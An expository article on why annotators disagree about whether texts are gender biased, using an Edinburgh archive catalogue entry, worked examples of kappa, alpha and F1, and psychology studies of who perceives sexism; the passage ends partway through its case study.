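# Disagreement about whether a description is gender biased, and what it means for labelling bias datasets

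## What a gender-bias label records and how agreement is measured

Gender-biased language is wording, or an omission, that treats or presents people unequally because of their gender. Researchers who study it, or who want to train software to find it, need many examples, so they ask people, called annotators, to read texts and mark the biased ones. The category an annotator assigns to a text, such as "stereotype" or "not sexist", is a label. Usually two or more annotators read each text, and the researchers then merge their labels into one. But careful annotators often disagree, and a merged label alone doesn't show whether the text was contested, meaning that the annotators did not all give it the same label.

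An archive catalogue in Edinburgh has an entry on which such a disagreement is easy to imagine. It describes the papers of a doctor born in 1898, and Havens, Terras and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, use two sentences from its biographical note as an example. As "a young married woman with two small children", the doctor found it "difficult to keep her medical career going". She tried twice to go back to medicine full-time, "but this just wasn't to be". (The heading of the entry has her as Susan Binnie Anderson, and Havens and colleagues call her Dr Anderson. The biography itself has Susan Anderson Binnie.)

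The case for calling the passage biased rests on what its wording takes for granted, since it contains no insult or openly stereotyped word. Havens and colleagues suggest that one could find in it an assumption that a young wife and mother cannot have a medical career. They add that the cataloguer did not consider that a patriarchal society may have caused her difficulty. The rest of the note gives this reading some support. Her brother was also a doctor, and the cataloguer recorded his service on submarines and his practice in Midcalder without mentioning whether he had a wife or children.

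On the other hand, Havens and colleagues point out that the husband may also have struggled to keep his career going, in which case the note is about how hard it is to be a parent. They remark that the description gives no information about him, which is true of the sentences they quote but not of the full entry. That entry, the University of Edinburgh's *Susan Binnie Anderson*, names him as Donald Moodie, an artist on the staff of Edinburgh College of Art. It also says, in a clause they leave out, that she did manage "a few locums" (temporary posts covering for other doctors) in the Highlands and Islands. That clause makes it harder to argue that the cataloguer thought marriage and medicine incompatible.

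The parenthood reading is probably wrong as history, at least for this couple. According to the Royal Scottish Academy's obituary of Moodie, he joined the college staff in 1919 and resigned from teaching only after a severe illness in 1955, so having two small children evidently did not end his career. But this does not determine whether the note should be labelled biased. If the note accurately reports an unequal life, one reader will hold that accurate reports are not biased, while another will object that the cataloguer made the inequality look natural by leaving it unexplained.

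### Five ways two readers can differ

Suppose two annotators read the note and only one of them labels it biased. At least five different things could have happened.

One of them may have made a careless mistake. The entry opens with a long inventory of examination certificates and class tickets, and a tired annotator can easily miss the one relevant sentence. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers with experience of annotation projects, and several attributed such mistakes to fatigue or to shortcuts like scanning for keywords. An annotator who made this kind of mistake would correct the label on a second look, without having to be persuaded.

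Two attentive annotators can still take the sentence to mean different things. "As a young married woman" may mean "because she was one", in which case the cataloguer offered her sex and her marriage as the explanation for the trouble, or "when she was one", in which case the phrase only dates it. Researchers often treat disagreeing labels as a sign of such different interpretations. Havens and colleagues also allow that annotators can understand a text in exactly the same way and hold different opinions about it.

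Annotators also differ in what they know about the facts or the period. An annotator who has only the quoted sentences does not know about the locums or Moodie's post, and one who knows how employers of the 1920s treated married women doctors may notice an omission in what others read as a plain statement. Sometimes annotators need to know about the writer. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, where a reader must know who wrote it to judge whether it is hate speech. Knowledge of a word's history also matters. At a workshop that Havens and colleagues held with Edinburgh's archivists and other heritage staff, participants discussed how "mistress" has become offensive over time while "queer" has become less so.

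The two annotators may also agree about the meaning and the facts but differ in threshold, which is how strong the signs of bias must be before they apply the label. Both may notice a faint suggestion that motherhood and medicine do not mix, but only one thinks that is enough. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking annotators to compare texts instead of giving a yes or a no, because a strict annotator and a lenient one can rank texts identically. In *Fifty Shades of Bias* (2023), a dataset of 1,000 English texts generated by GPT, annotators compared statements and picked the most and the least biased. A statement's score is the share of times they chose it as most biased minus the share of times they chose it as least biased.

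The disagreement may extend to what gender bias is. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2020) defines biased language as language that "creates or reinforces inequitable power relations among people", restricting the identity of some through simplified, dehumanizing or judgmental words and favouring others. Their later papers narrow this to gender. The annotators of *Fifty Shades of Bias* worked with a different definition, "the systematic, unequal treatment based on one's gender", and were encouraged to trust their instincts. *Gender Bias in Text* (Doughman and Khreich, 2022) lists types of bias, including the "his" in "a programmer must carry his laptop", words such as "chairman", and stereotypes.

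Annotators using these definitions may label the Anderson entry differently. One thinking about power could readily label it biased. One thinking about unequal treatment would want to know how the same cataloguer described men, and might look at the lines on the brother. An annotator with the list would find no generic "he" or "chairman", and would have to decide whether the sentence is a stereotype.

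Most large datasets use the label "sexist", which is narrower than any of these and covers text that demeans, stereotypes or discriminates by gender. Researchers distinguish several kinds of sexism. Hostile sexism is open antagonism to women; Doughman and Khreich give the example "Women are incompetent at work." Benevolent sexism is flattering but restrictive, as when a speaker's friendly tone implies that women need special treatment and men's protection. Doughman and Khreich's example is a remark that people must be surprised at how smart somebody is, "for a girl". Modern sexism is the denial that discrimination against women persists. The Anderson entry does not clearly fit any of the three, and an annotator offered only "sexist" and "not sexist" might well choose the second while still thinking the entry biased.

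Published classifications of disagreement use different categories from these because they serve other purposes. Harvey and colleagues sort annotation problems by what would fix them, into error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and identity. Error corresponds roughly to a slip. Ambiguity means that the instructions do not settle the answer. Impossibility means that the text itself does not settle it, and includes many cases of missing facts. Subjectivity covers judgements that depend on an annotator's values, and identity covers the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI system standing in for people whose preferences the researchers want. A difference of threshold counts as ambiguity if the instructions never explained how strong the signs must be, and otherwise probably as subjectivity.

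Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, use three broad headings (data, task and annotator) and warn that these interact, so the same text can be unambiguous under one task and ambiguous under another. The Anderson entry is an example. If asked whether it contains a derogatory word for women, nearly everybody would say no.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose work Harvey and colleagues cite, found that managers of annotation projects often treat all low agreement as error, and respond by rejecting large numbers of annotators' work and not paying for it. If unclear instructions caused the disagreement, the next group of annotators will disagree just as much.

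### How a labelled dataset is made

The choice of texts for a dataset affects how much disagreement there will be about the labels. Doughman and Khreich wanted examples of generic pronouns, so they searched Google for sentences in which an occupation comes before a gendered pronoun. They favoured questions ("How often does a programmer update his skills?") because the pronoun in a question seldom refers to a particular person. The search gave them 700 sentences covering 29 occupations. An archive catalogue is very different, because long stretches of it are lists of papers and any bias may be in a subordinate clause.

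Researchers must also decide how much text each label covers. One person whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotyping, including passages that hypersexualized women. Interruptions made it hard to label sentence by sentence, so the team moved to longer units, expecting agreement to rise. Agreement rose, but the labels now measured something slightly different, because three references to a woman wanting sex in one exchange counted only once. Hearing such a thing repeatedly probably affects a jury more than hearing it once.

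The annotators then receive instructions, which include a definition, some examples and perhaps rules for awkward cases. They use their own judgement on anything the instructions leave open. Doughman and Khreich gave their annotators a guide of about ten sentences and mixed in a few items with known answers to check that people had understood.

Annotators can be experts, students, paid crowdworkers recruited online or, increasingly, AI systems. Doughman and Khreich used nine graduate-level students, most of whom already knew the study's list of bias types. For the Edinburgh catalogue, Havens, Terras and colleagues hired doctoral students with experience in archives or gender studies (*Uncertainty and Inclusivity in Gender Bias Annotation*, 2022). The labels can apply to a whole text or a highlighted phrase, and can be a yes or no, a category or a rating.

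The last step is to merge the labels by majority vote, discussion or another rule. Under a majority vote, a description that two of three annotators call biased gets the same label as one that all three call biased. A soft label would record that only two thirds of the annotators called the first description biased. Several of the researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues believed that some of their texts were truly ambiguous, but they still needed a single label for each text for the work that followed.

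That work is mostly of two kinds. Developers train a classifier on part of the dataset and test it on the rest, counting it as right when it reproduces the merged label. Others want to know how much biased language a collection contains and where it is. Havens and colleagues built their classifiers for archivists, several of whom thought they would be useful for picking out descriptions for a person to review. Both groups treat the merged label as the truth. Whether a contested text has a true label at all is a separate dispute.

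The large datasets consist mostly of Twitter posts. Doughman and Khreich list seven earlier datasets, of 5,000 to 22,000 items each, and observe that nearly all treat sexist statements as the only form of gender bias. Agreement on whether a tweet is sexist is therefore weak evidence of agreement on whether an archivist's description is gender biased.

### Kappa, alpha and F1

Inter-annotator agreement is how far different annotators give the same labels to the same texts. The obvious measure is the share of texts on which they match. Its weakness is that two people labelling at random would also match on some texts, and on a great many if both of them nearly always answer "not biased". Kappa corrects for this:

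kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Suppose two annotators label 100 descriptions and agree on 90 of them, calling 45 biased and 45 not biased. Each annotator calls five of the other ten biased, so each calls 50 descriptions biased in total. If their labels were independent, both would answer "biased" on 0.5 × 0.5 of the descriptions and "not biased" on another 0.5 × 0.5, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

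If bias is rare, the annotators might agree that 5 descriptions are biased and 85 are not. They still agree on 90 descriptions out of 100, and the ten disagreements again split evenly, so each annotator uses the label "biased" ten times. Chance agreement is (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9), or 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, about 0.44.

The lower figure reflects real disagreement. Of the 15 descriptions that at least one annotator called biased in the rare-bias case, both called only 5 biased. They agree well about which descriptions are harmless but poorly about which are biased, and somebody building a bias dataset needs agreement about the biased ones. But the figure also depends heavily on how common bias is in the sample, which the annotators don't control. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, warn that kappa can be close to 0 even when raters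 agree on 85% of cases, if most of the cases are alike.

Chance agreement can also be defined in more than one way. The calculation above is Cohen's kappa, which sets the chance level from how often each annotator says "biased". Vanbelle and colleagues describe a version that treats each label as a fair coin flip, so chance agreement between two labels is always 0.50. Both of the invented cases score 0.80 on that version. A reported kappa is hard to interpret unless the researchers specify which version they used.

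Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of them, and to datasets in which not everybody labelled every text. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how often two labels would differ if drawn at random from a pool of all the annotators' labels. Alpha can also count some disagreements as smaller than others, which is useful for ratings, where a 2 against a 3 matters less than a 1 against a 5. For the two invented cases, alpha is 0.80 and 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

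Doughman and Khreich report an alpha of 0.75 for their pronoun sentences, and conclude that the data are clear and unambiguous and that the annotators share an understanding of the criteria. The conclusion about criteria is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the annotators themselves considered the sentences biased. They had to decide whether a pronoun referred to a particular person or to anyone in the occupation, which is close to a question of grammar. Someone who thinks the generic "his" is harmless could follow the guide and label it biased every time. Harvey and colleagues make the more general point that agreement bears on whether a measurement is repeatable, and that annotators can agree while all misunderstanding the concept in the same way.

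F1 measures the overlap between two sets of labels on a scale from 0 to 1, without correcting for chance. Suppose one annotator marks 40 descriptions as biased, another marks 50, and 20 descriptions are in both sets. If the first annotator is the reference, the second annotator's precision is 0.40, because 20 of their 50 marks match the reference, and their recall is 0.50, because they found 20 of the reference's 40. F1 combines the two and equals twice the overlap divided by the total number of marks: (2 × 20) / (40 + 50), or 0.44. Using the second annotator as the reference swaps precision and recall but doesn't change F1.

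A kappa of 0.44 and an F1 of 0.44 do not mean the same thing. F1 ignores the descriptions that neither annotator marked, while kappa depends on how many there are. This makes F1 convenient when annotators highlight phrases, since nobody can count the phrases they left unmarked. If the annotators marked 40 and 50 descriptions in a set of 100, with 20 in common, they agreed on 50 of the 100. Chance agreement is also 0.50, so kappa is 0. With the same marks in a set of 1,000, kappa is 0.42.

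| Invented case | Both "biased" | Only first | Only second | Neither | Agreement | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias common | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Bias rare | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Bias rare, first annotator more lenient in applying the label | 5 | 10 | 0 | 85 | 90% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 40 and 50 marks, 100 descriptions | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.44 |
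| 40 and 50 marks, 1,000 descriptions | 20 | 20 | 30 | 930 | 95% | 0.42 | 0.44 |

As the unmarked part grows, kappa approaches F1. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* proposes a kappa for when there are too many unmarked items to count, with the same formula as F1. For ordinary datasets, no fixed rule converts one score into the other. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) adds that agreement scores change with the number of annotators and with how finely the labels divide the material, so comparing even two kappas from different projects takes some care.

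Neither score identifies the cause of a disagreement. Both are calculated only from a table of counts, and ten split descriptions count the same whether they result from slips or from different ideas of gender bias. In the third row of the table, the first annotator marked every description that the second did and ten more, as one would expect from a lower threshold. In the second row, the disagreements run both ways, as they might if both annotators were tired. The two rows have kappas of 0.46 and 0.44 and the same F1.

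The counts behind an agreement score can suggest why raters disagree. Vanbelle and colleagues give an invented example in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal. Four of them call between 6 and 9 traces abnormal, and the fifth calls 12. Kappa is 0.45 for all five and 0.75 without the fifth. This suggests that the fifth has a lower threshold for calling a trace abnormal, though an unusual idea of what "abnormal" means could produce the same counts. With only 20 traces, the 95% confidence interval around 0.45 is also wide, running from 0.22 to 0.67.

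Two annotators can give a description the same label for different reasons, and they would still count as being in full agreement. At the Edinburgh workshop, participants discussed a description of a woman's newspaper cuttings that had already been labelled a stereotype. One asked whether the reason was that it associated a woman with "housekeeping". Another had thought the problem was that it reduced her reading to "general interests".

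To find the cause of a disagreement, researchers need something besides the labels, such as a second reading by the same annotator or a note of the reasons. Notes explained one gap in the Edinburgh project, where Havens and colleagues measured agreement with F1. One annotator did not count a shortened name as an omission if the full name appeared anywhere in the collection's descriptions, while two others counted it unless the full name appeared in the same description.

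## Surveys and experiments on who calls a text sexist

Psychologists collected this kind of extra information long before bias datasets existed. In a typical study, they ask people how sexist a wording or remark is and, in a separate questionnaire, what they believe about women and men. Comparing the answers gives some idea of why readers differ. Participants usually give ratings on a scale, whereas an annotator would have to choose a label.

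### Which wordings readers call sexist

Murdock and Forsyth (1985), in *Is Gender-Biased Language Sexist?*, asked 139 people taking evening classes at a large urban university to rate 30 separate sentences from 1 ("not sexist at all") to 7 ("extremely sexist"). At the time, writers disagreed about whether "he" for people in general was sexist or merely inaccurate. Twenty-six of the sentences contained gender-biased language, which Murdock and Forsyth defined as wording that the American Psychological Association told its authors to avoid, including the generic "he" and "man" and stereotyped descriptions. Participants also filled in the Attitudes Toward Women Scale, a questionnaire about women's roles in society, and Murdock and Forsyth split them at the median score into a "liberal" and a "traditional" half.

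| Sentence (some shortened) | Liberal half | Traditional half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A police officer "had confronted this same motorist several days before" | 1.04 | 1.20 | −0.16 |
| "The chairman decided that the question should be brought to a vote" | 2.58 | 1.97 | 0.61 |
| Thanks to "Mr. Henry Taylor and Mrs. John Alkind" | 4.16 | 2.41 | 1.75 |
| Scientists in the midst of discovery "neglect their wives and children" | 5.06 | 3.81 | 1.25 |
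| Businesses want "ambitious men and aggressive women" | 5.63 | 4.78 | 0.85 |
| Women, as usual, "preferred to gossip rather than work" | 6.26 | 5.82 | 0.44 |

Ratings depended more on a sentence's wording than on the reader's politics. Average ratings for the 30 sentences ranged from 1.13 to 6.06, while the largest gap between the liberal half of readers and the other half was 1.75. The liberal half gave higher ratings to 19 of the 26 biased sentences, although a few of those differences are significant only at the 10% level.

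The two halves agreed fairly well at both ends of the scale and disagreed most in the middle. Nearly everybody thought the gossip sentence was sexist, though the gap there may be small partly because the scale stopped at 7. The sentence that divided them most gives a man his own name and a woman her husband's. It contains no insult, and a reader can easily take it as ordinary politeness. The published F ratios imply that attitudes account for about 18% of the variation in ratings of that sentence and about 3% for the one with "chairman". Any bias in the Edinburgh catalogue's note on Dr Anderson lies in what the writer took for granted, as in the sentence about the scientists, so readers' attitudes probably matter a good deal there.

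Murdock and Forsyth had predicted that men would give lower ratings than women but found no such difference. With only 40 men in the sample, they could have missed a small difference. They also found no effect of race, age, marital status or student status.

### Beliefs, definitions and the gap between men and women

A reader's attitudes could lead them to overlook a text's wording, or to notice it and see nothing wrong. *Understanding Subtle Sexism* (Swim, Mallett and Stangor, 2004) defined sexist language as speech that reinforces gender stereotypes and status differences between women and men. It found that people with modern sexist beliefs, who deny that discrimination against women persists, were less likely to detect such language. The analysis attributed this to their not defining it as sexist.

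Of the five sources of disagreement, this result best supports a difference in what people think gender bias is. Carelessness would not explain it, because a careless reader would still agree that the wording was sexist when asked directly. A difference of threshold could explain it, since someone who finds "chairman" faintly sexist, but not enough to bother about, may also answer that it isn't sexist. The result is also slightly circular, because believing that sexism has become rare largely implies that most everyday remarks are not examples of it.

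The next year Swim, Mallett and colleagues (2005), in *Judgments of sexism*, asked psychology students to judge beliefs instead of wordings. The 56 women and 41 men first stated how far they agreed with the statements in four questionnaires on sexism. Several weeks later they rated how sexist the same statements were, from 0 to 6. Traditional beliefs about gender roles averaged 5.15, hostile sexism 4.11, benevolent sexism 3.63 and modern sexism 2.67. The students also disagreed more about the subtler beliefs, with a standard deviation of 1.43 for modern sexism compared with 0.88 for traditional beliefs. Some of that difference is probably because the traditional beliefs were rated so near the top of the scale.

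Across these beliefs and a list of everyday behaviours, men gave an average rating of 3.68 and women 4.11. The gap is about 0.55 of a standard deviation, which psychologists would usually call medium-sized. If a man and a woman were picked at random from such a group, the woman's rating would be higher about 65% of the time, so a reader's gender is a poor guide to their judgement.

For the beliefs, the students' own agreement with the statements fully accounted for the gap between men and women in calling them sexist. Men agreed with more of the statements, and people tended not to call a statement sexist if they agreed with it. It is less clear whether students decide that a belief isn't sexist because they hold it and don't think of themselves as sexist, or hold it because they never saw anything sexist in it. Swim and colleagues tested both orders and preferred the one in which gender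 affects agreement and agreement affects the judgement. But the two models fitted the data equally well, and the test statistics they used to choose between them were close, at 2.54 and 2.27. The p-values reported for these statistics, .02 and .15, are hard to reconcile with such similar figures.

Douglas and Sutton (2014), in *"A Giant Leap for Mankind", but What About Women?*, suspected that attitudes to women were only part of the reason men and women view sexist language differently. They gave 149 British undergraduates a questionnaire on sexist language and five measures that might explain a gender gap in the answers: hostile sexism, benevolent sexism, attitudes toward women, gender-specific system justification (the belief that relations between men and women are fair as they stand), and social dominance orientation (a preference for hierarchy among social groups).

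On a five-point scale where higher scores mean less support for nonsexist language, men averaged 3.41 and women 3.13. Douglas and Sutton call this a strong gender difference, which seems overstated, because scores correlated with gender at only 0.23, so gender accounted for about 5% of the variation. Scores correlated most strongly with social dominance orientation, at 0.42. When Douglas and Sutton put all five measures into one model, only system justification and social dominance orientation explained a statistically significant part of the gender gap, and the confidence interval for system justification barely excluded zero.

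Attitudes toward women may still matter. They correlated at 0.52 with social dominance orientation, and a sample of 149 people is too small to separate the influence of the two precisely.

Douglas and Sutton's questionnaire also measured more than the judgement of texts, combining ratings of phrases ("Alice Jones should be chairman of our committee") with opinions on whether the whole subject is trivial and willingness to write "Ms". *Sexism and Attitudes Toward Gender-Neutral Language*, a survey of 446 students in Britain and Switzerland, suits the question here better because it separates recognising sexist language from attitudes to language reform. A footnote in Douglas and Sutton's study suggests that such distinctions matter. They also asked the students how likely they were to use sayings such as "May the best man win". Men preferred the sexist sayings more strongly than women did,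 but that preference had practically no correlation (0.006) with scores on the main questionnaire.

Despite these weaknesses, both studies attribute most of the difference between men and women to beliefs, so hiring equal numbers of male and female annotators may still produce a group that thinks alike.

### A recent survey, and a puzzle about neutral scenes

For the Auckland University of Technology thesis *When Is Sexism Seen as Sexist?*, Montesclaros (2026) used flyers and social media advertisements to recruit participants who were not only students. In August 2025, 220 people in New Zealand read short scenes and rated how sexist each was from 1 to 4. They were aged 17 to 67, and 68% were women. In one of the scenes showing benevolent sexism, a man on a camping trip takes a heavy backpack from a woman and tells her she should be relaxing.

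Participants rated the hostile scenes as most sexist, then the benevolent ones, then the neutral ones. The differences were very large, with the type of scene accounting for about 82% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained. Hostile sexism also ranked above benevolent sexism in the 2005 results, and PsyPost's *Bystander blindspot* (2024) reports that bystanders to workplace sexism also often overlook the benevolent form.

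Beliefs mattered here too. Participants who scored higher on hostile sexism gave lower ratings to the hostile scenes (a correlation of −0.54) and the benevolent ones (−0.39). A higher threshold for calling anything sexist would not explain this pattern, because it should also have lowered their ratings of the neutral scenes, which they rated somewhat higher than other participants did (0.25). The traditional half of Murdock and Forsyth's participants likewise gave higher ratings to two of the unbiased sentences.

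Perhaps these readers have a different idea of sexism and see it where others don't. Careless answering could also produce the pattern. The average scores for hostile sexism were close to the bottom of the range, so someone who clicked at random would score as unusually sexist. They would also rate the hostile scenes too low and the neutral scenes too high. Montesclaros removed 22 entries that appeared to come from bots, but inattentive humans are harder to detect.

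### The speaker's gender and intent

Each of Montesclaros's scenes had two versions, identical except for whether a man or a woman behaved in the sexist way, and each participant read one version. Participants rated the hostile scenes as more sexist when the offender was a man. The difference for the benevolent scenes was in the same direction but not quite significant (p = .059), and there was no difference for the neutral scenes.

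These effects are small, and the overall one disappeared when Montesclaros adjusted for the participant's gender and for which set of scenes the participant had read. After the adjustment, the offender's gender still mattered more in some types of scene than in others, but this interaction accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Montesclaros cites a much bigger effect from a 1991 experiment by Baron, Burgess and Kao, whose participants were eight times more likely to perceive an action as sexist when a man did it. In another study Montesclaros cites, people thought a sexist comment was less sexist when it came from a boyfriend than from a boss or a stranger.

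Annotators often don't know who wrote a text, but they may guess the writer's gender. In a second study, Murdock and Forsyth gave 134 people one of three versions of an essay, supposedly by another student, and asked whether a man or a woman had written it. Liberal participants thought the author of the most biased version was probably a man, while traditional participants were unsure. If readers infer the writer's gender from the bias and then judge the bias partly by that gender, removing names from a dataset will not entirely remove the effect of the writer's gender on the labels.

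Intent has a clearer influence. *The Role of Intent and Harm in Judgments of Prejudice and Discrimination* (Swim, Scott and colleagues, 2003) reports four experiments on behaviour. Participants were more likely to call an act discriminatory, and the person prejudiced, if the person had meant it. When the intent was uncertain, the harm to the target influenced how they judged the act, and through that how they judged the person. They were more cautious about judging the person than the act. Some disagreement over the Anderson note could arise because one reader takes "biased" to describe a sentence and another takes it as an accusation against the cataloguer.

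Bieselt's master's thesis at the University of Twente describes a real dispute over whether a text was sexist. In 2015 a woman named Proudman publicly objected to a LinkedIn message in which a man named Carter-Silk remarked on her looks in her profile picture. She considered the message sexist because the site exists to display people's professional work. Several women praised her for objecting, while other people abused her, some with rape threats. Bieselt suggests that some people judge such cases by the harm done and others by the writer's intent. If so, two readers can agree on what a message means and what its writer intended, and still disagree about whether it is sexist.

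The extent of harm may affect judgements mostly by changing people's threshold for calling something discriminatory. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, which is how well people tell discriminatory decisions from fair ones, from response bias, which is how ready they are to answer "discriminatory". A simple count of "yes" answers mixes the two. In three studies of corporate decisions, the extent of the harm had a small effect on sensitivity and a large one on response bias. Most text studies cannot separate them, because doing so requires cases for which the researchers already know the right answer. Researchers can construct a company's decisions so that some are unfair, but it's hard to see how they could do the same for a biographical note without settling the disputed question in advance.

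### What different readers notice in chatbot stories

The studies so far mostly compare women with men. Montesclaros had 18 non-binary participants but considered them too few to include in the analyses by gender. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men about stories that ChatGPT had generated. Each story showed a man, a woman, a non-binary person or simply "a person" in a situation such as buying a car or applying for jobs. The stories came from GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, but the study is still relevant here because it examines how people read them.

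The women disliked how female characters came across as emotional, hesitant or shy, and one said that for women the theme was always independence. Most of the men had no complaint about the stories with female characters, calling them "mellow", "creative" or "quite perfect". Three men thought the tone stereotypical or full of assumptions, but none found the stories offensive. A non-binary or transgender participant thought a character called Grace was cisgender (identifying with the gender assigned at birth) by default, because otherwise there would be "a more complicated story". This comment concerns something left out of the story, which readers can notice only if they know what might have been included.

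Participants from all three groups noticed that the stories about non-binary characters dwelt on identity. One man said the emphasis was more on the non-binary part than on buying the car. Several non-binary and transgender participants found the stories condescending or offensive, but two of the men saw nothing wrong with them, and some of the women felt unqualified to judge. This disagreement probably had more to do with how much harm each reader thought the stories could do, and so with their threshold for calling a story biased, than with what the stories contained.

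Groups of eight or nine people are too small to represent women, men or non-binary people in general. The interviewers also asked participants directly whether ChatGPT was making assumptions about gender and whether a story could be offensive or harmful, which encourages people to look for problems they might otherwise have overlooked.

### From rated sentences to labelled texts

The same difficulty affects Murdock and Forsyth's first study, as they acknowledge, because anyone who rates 30 sentences in a row for sexism will start looking for it. Their essay study was less direct, mixing questions about sexism with others about the essay's content and style. One version of the essay contained the phrase "ambitious men and aggressive women" from the earlier sentence, along with generic pronouns. The sentence averaged 5.17 out of 7 on its own, but the essay containing the phrase averaged only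 3.1 on a nine-point scale, against 2.5 for a version with only generic wording and 1.4 for a neutral one. The figures are not strictly comparable because the participants and scales differed, but readers seem to give a biased phrase less weight when a page of other text surrounds it. Archive descriptions are mostly other text, so ratings of invented sentences probably exaggerate how readily people would call the descriptions biased.

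The samples are also narrow. Swim and colleagues' 2005 participants were nearly all young white Americans on one psychology course, and 86% of Douglas and Sutton's students were white. Where researchers varied the speaker or the intent, they can conclude that the change affected the judgement. They could not assign participants their beliefs, so the link between attitudes and ratings is only a correlation. Education or political allegiance, for instance, could influence both.

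Murdock and Forsyth also point out that a phrase is not wrong just because people dislike it. Yet they suggest that women with "forwardlooking attitudes" can in a sense be considered the ultimate judges, and they are reassured that these women agreed with the guidelines. This chooses the judges partly by their opinions, and a participant with traditional attitudes would have had good reason to object.

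The difference between two groups' average ratings gives little idea of how often two individual readers would disagree about a particular text. Participants in the rating studies by Murdock and Forsyth and by Montesclaros also gave a number without a reason, and Montesclaros recommends that future studies let participants explain their ratings in their own words.

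## A case study of five annotators and an archive catalogue

The University of Edinburgh project behind the Anderson example asked its annotators to give their reasons in a short note whenever they labelled a passage as a stereotype or an omission. Havens and colleagues also published the counts behind each pair of annotators' agreement, which can be used to test some explanations of why they differed. The texts are archivists' descriptions of letters, photographs, drawings and other historical items.

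### The catalogue and the labels

The descriptions come from the online catalogue of the university's Centre for Research Collections, whose archivists had already found gender bias in the catalogue and were trying to reduce it. The researchers took the first fifth of the text, 11,888 descriptions totalling 399,957 words. (The data statement in their appendix puts the total at about 256,000 words.) Titles make up two fifths of the descriptions and average 11 words. Only 576 are biographical or historical notes like the one on Dr Anderson, but these average 130 words, which gave the writer much more room to characterise someone.

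Many of the labels record gendered wording, which need not be biased. Annotators marked gendered pronouns ("he"), gendered roles ("Lady", "son") and job titles. They also labelled each person's name as feminine, masculine, non-binary or unknown, based on the pronouns, titles and roles in the same description. Havens and colleagues wanted these labels because using "he" far more often than "she" would indicate a bias in the collection as a whole, even if no single "he" is objectionable.

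Three other labels mark biased language itself. A generalization is a gender-specific term for a group that could include people of other genders, such as "workmen". A stereotype conveys too narrow an expectation of how somebody behaves or what they like, or reduces a person to one aspect. The example describes a woman called Jewel, who "took an active interest in her husband's work", travelled with him and sat on charitable committees. An omission focuses on one gender where more than one was involved, or defines a person by their relation to somebody else. One catalogue description of a group portrait names Laurencin, Apollinaire and Picasso but calls the fourth sitter only "his mistress".

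The researchers added the omission label after archivists told them they often found bias in descriptions that gave less information about women than about men. The annotators' instructions define omission broadly. Introducing a man as the son of Sir James Kerry counts because his mother is missing, and so does mentioning Mrs. Elizabeth Smith's husband without naming him. Given this breadth, it isn't surprising that annotators found many more omissions than stereotypes.

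### Who read what

The four hired annotators, all doctoral students, each worked 72 hours at £18.52 an hour. Havens (2022), in *Towards Gender Biased Language Classification*, reports spending another 86 hours as the lead annotator. All five annotators are women.

The researchers call the students A1 to A4. A1 and A2 labelled names, gendered words and generalizations, while A3 and A4 labelled job titles, stereotypes and omissions. The lead annotator used every label, so only three people judged each kind of bias. A1 and A3 read one part of the catalogue, and A2 and A4 read another that overlapped slightly with it. The lead annotator read all of the first part and some of the second.

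Havens and colleagues report that at least two annotators applied all the labels to every description, but their file counts make this doubtful. A4 left labels in 450 files. The lead annotator, who did not have time to read everything A4 read, left labels of the same kinds in only 149 of those files, and A3 did so in 57. For much of A4's part of the catalogue, a stereotype or omission label is probably one person's judgement.

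### Marking a word and judging a description

The researchers counted two annotators as agreeing if they put the same label on identical or overlapping passages. Havens chose F1 over a chance-corrected score because of doubts about the assumptions behind such scores and how to interpret them.

| Label | F1, lead annotator with A1 or A3 | F1, lead annotator with A2 or A4 | F1, A1 with A2 or A3 with A4 |
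|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Gendered role | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Job title | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Generalization | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Stereotype | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Omission | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

For gendered pronouns and roles, F1 was between 0.71 and 0.99. It was much lower for the biased language labels, at most 0.57 for stereotype, 0.56 for generalization and 0.48 for omission.

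Finding a pronoun takes hardly any judgement, because anyone who knows English can recognise "he" without having an opinion on whether it is harmful. A script had also labelled the gendered pronouns, gendered roles and job titles before the annotators started, so they only had to correct its mistakes. Two annotators who changed nothing would have agreed perfectly, so the high agreement scores partly reflect the script's labels.

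Nobody had marked possible stereotypes in advance, so each annotator had to notice something in a description, decide whether it misrepresented the person, and choose which words to highlight. Havens and colleagues also expected annotators to consider how the wording related to social hierarchies in present-day Britain. Two annotators could differ at any of these steps. If both thought a long biography stereotyped a woman but highlighted different sentences, the scoring would count two disagreements and no agreement.

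Overlapping definitions are a bigger problem than the length of the text. Generalization usually applies to a word or short phrase, but it has the lowest score in the table. In the files they both labelled, A1 marked nine generalizations and A2 marked 52, with only two in common. The instructions gave "chairman" as an example of a generalization, but the word also fits the definition of a gendered role, and annotators used the two labels inconsistently.

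### How far to look for a full name

A3 was the annotator mentioned earlier who accepted an incomplete name if the full one appeared anywhere in the collection. A4 and the lead annotator wanted the full name in the same description.

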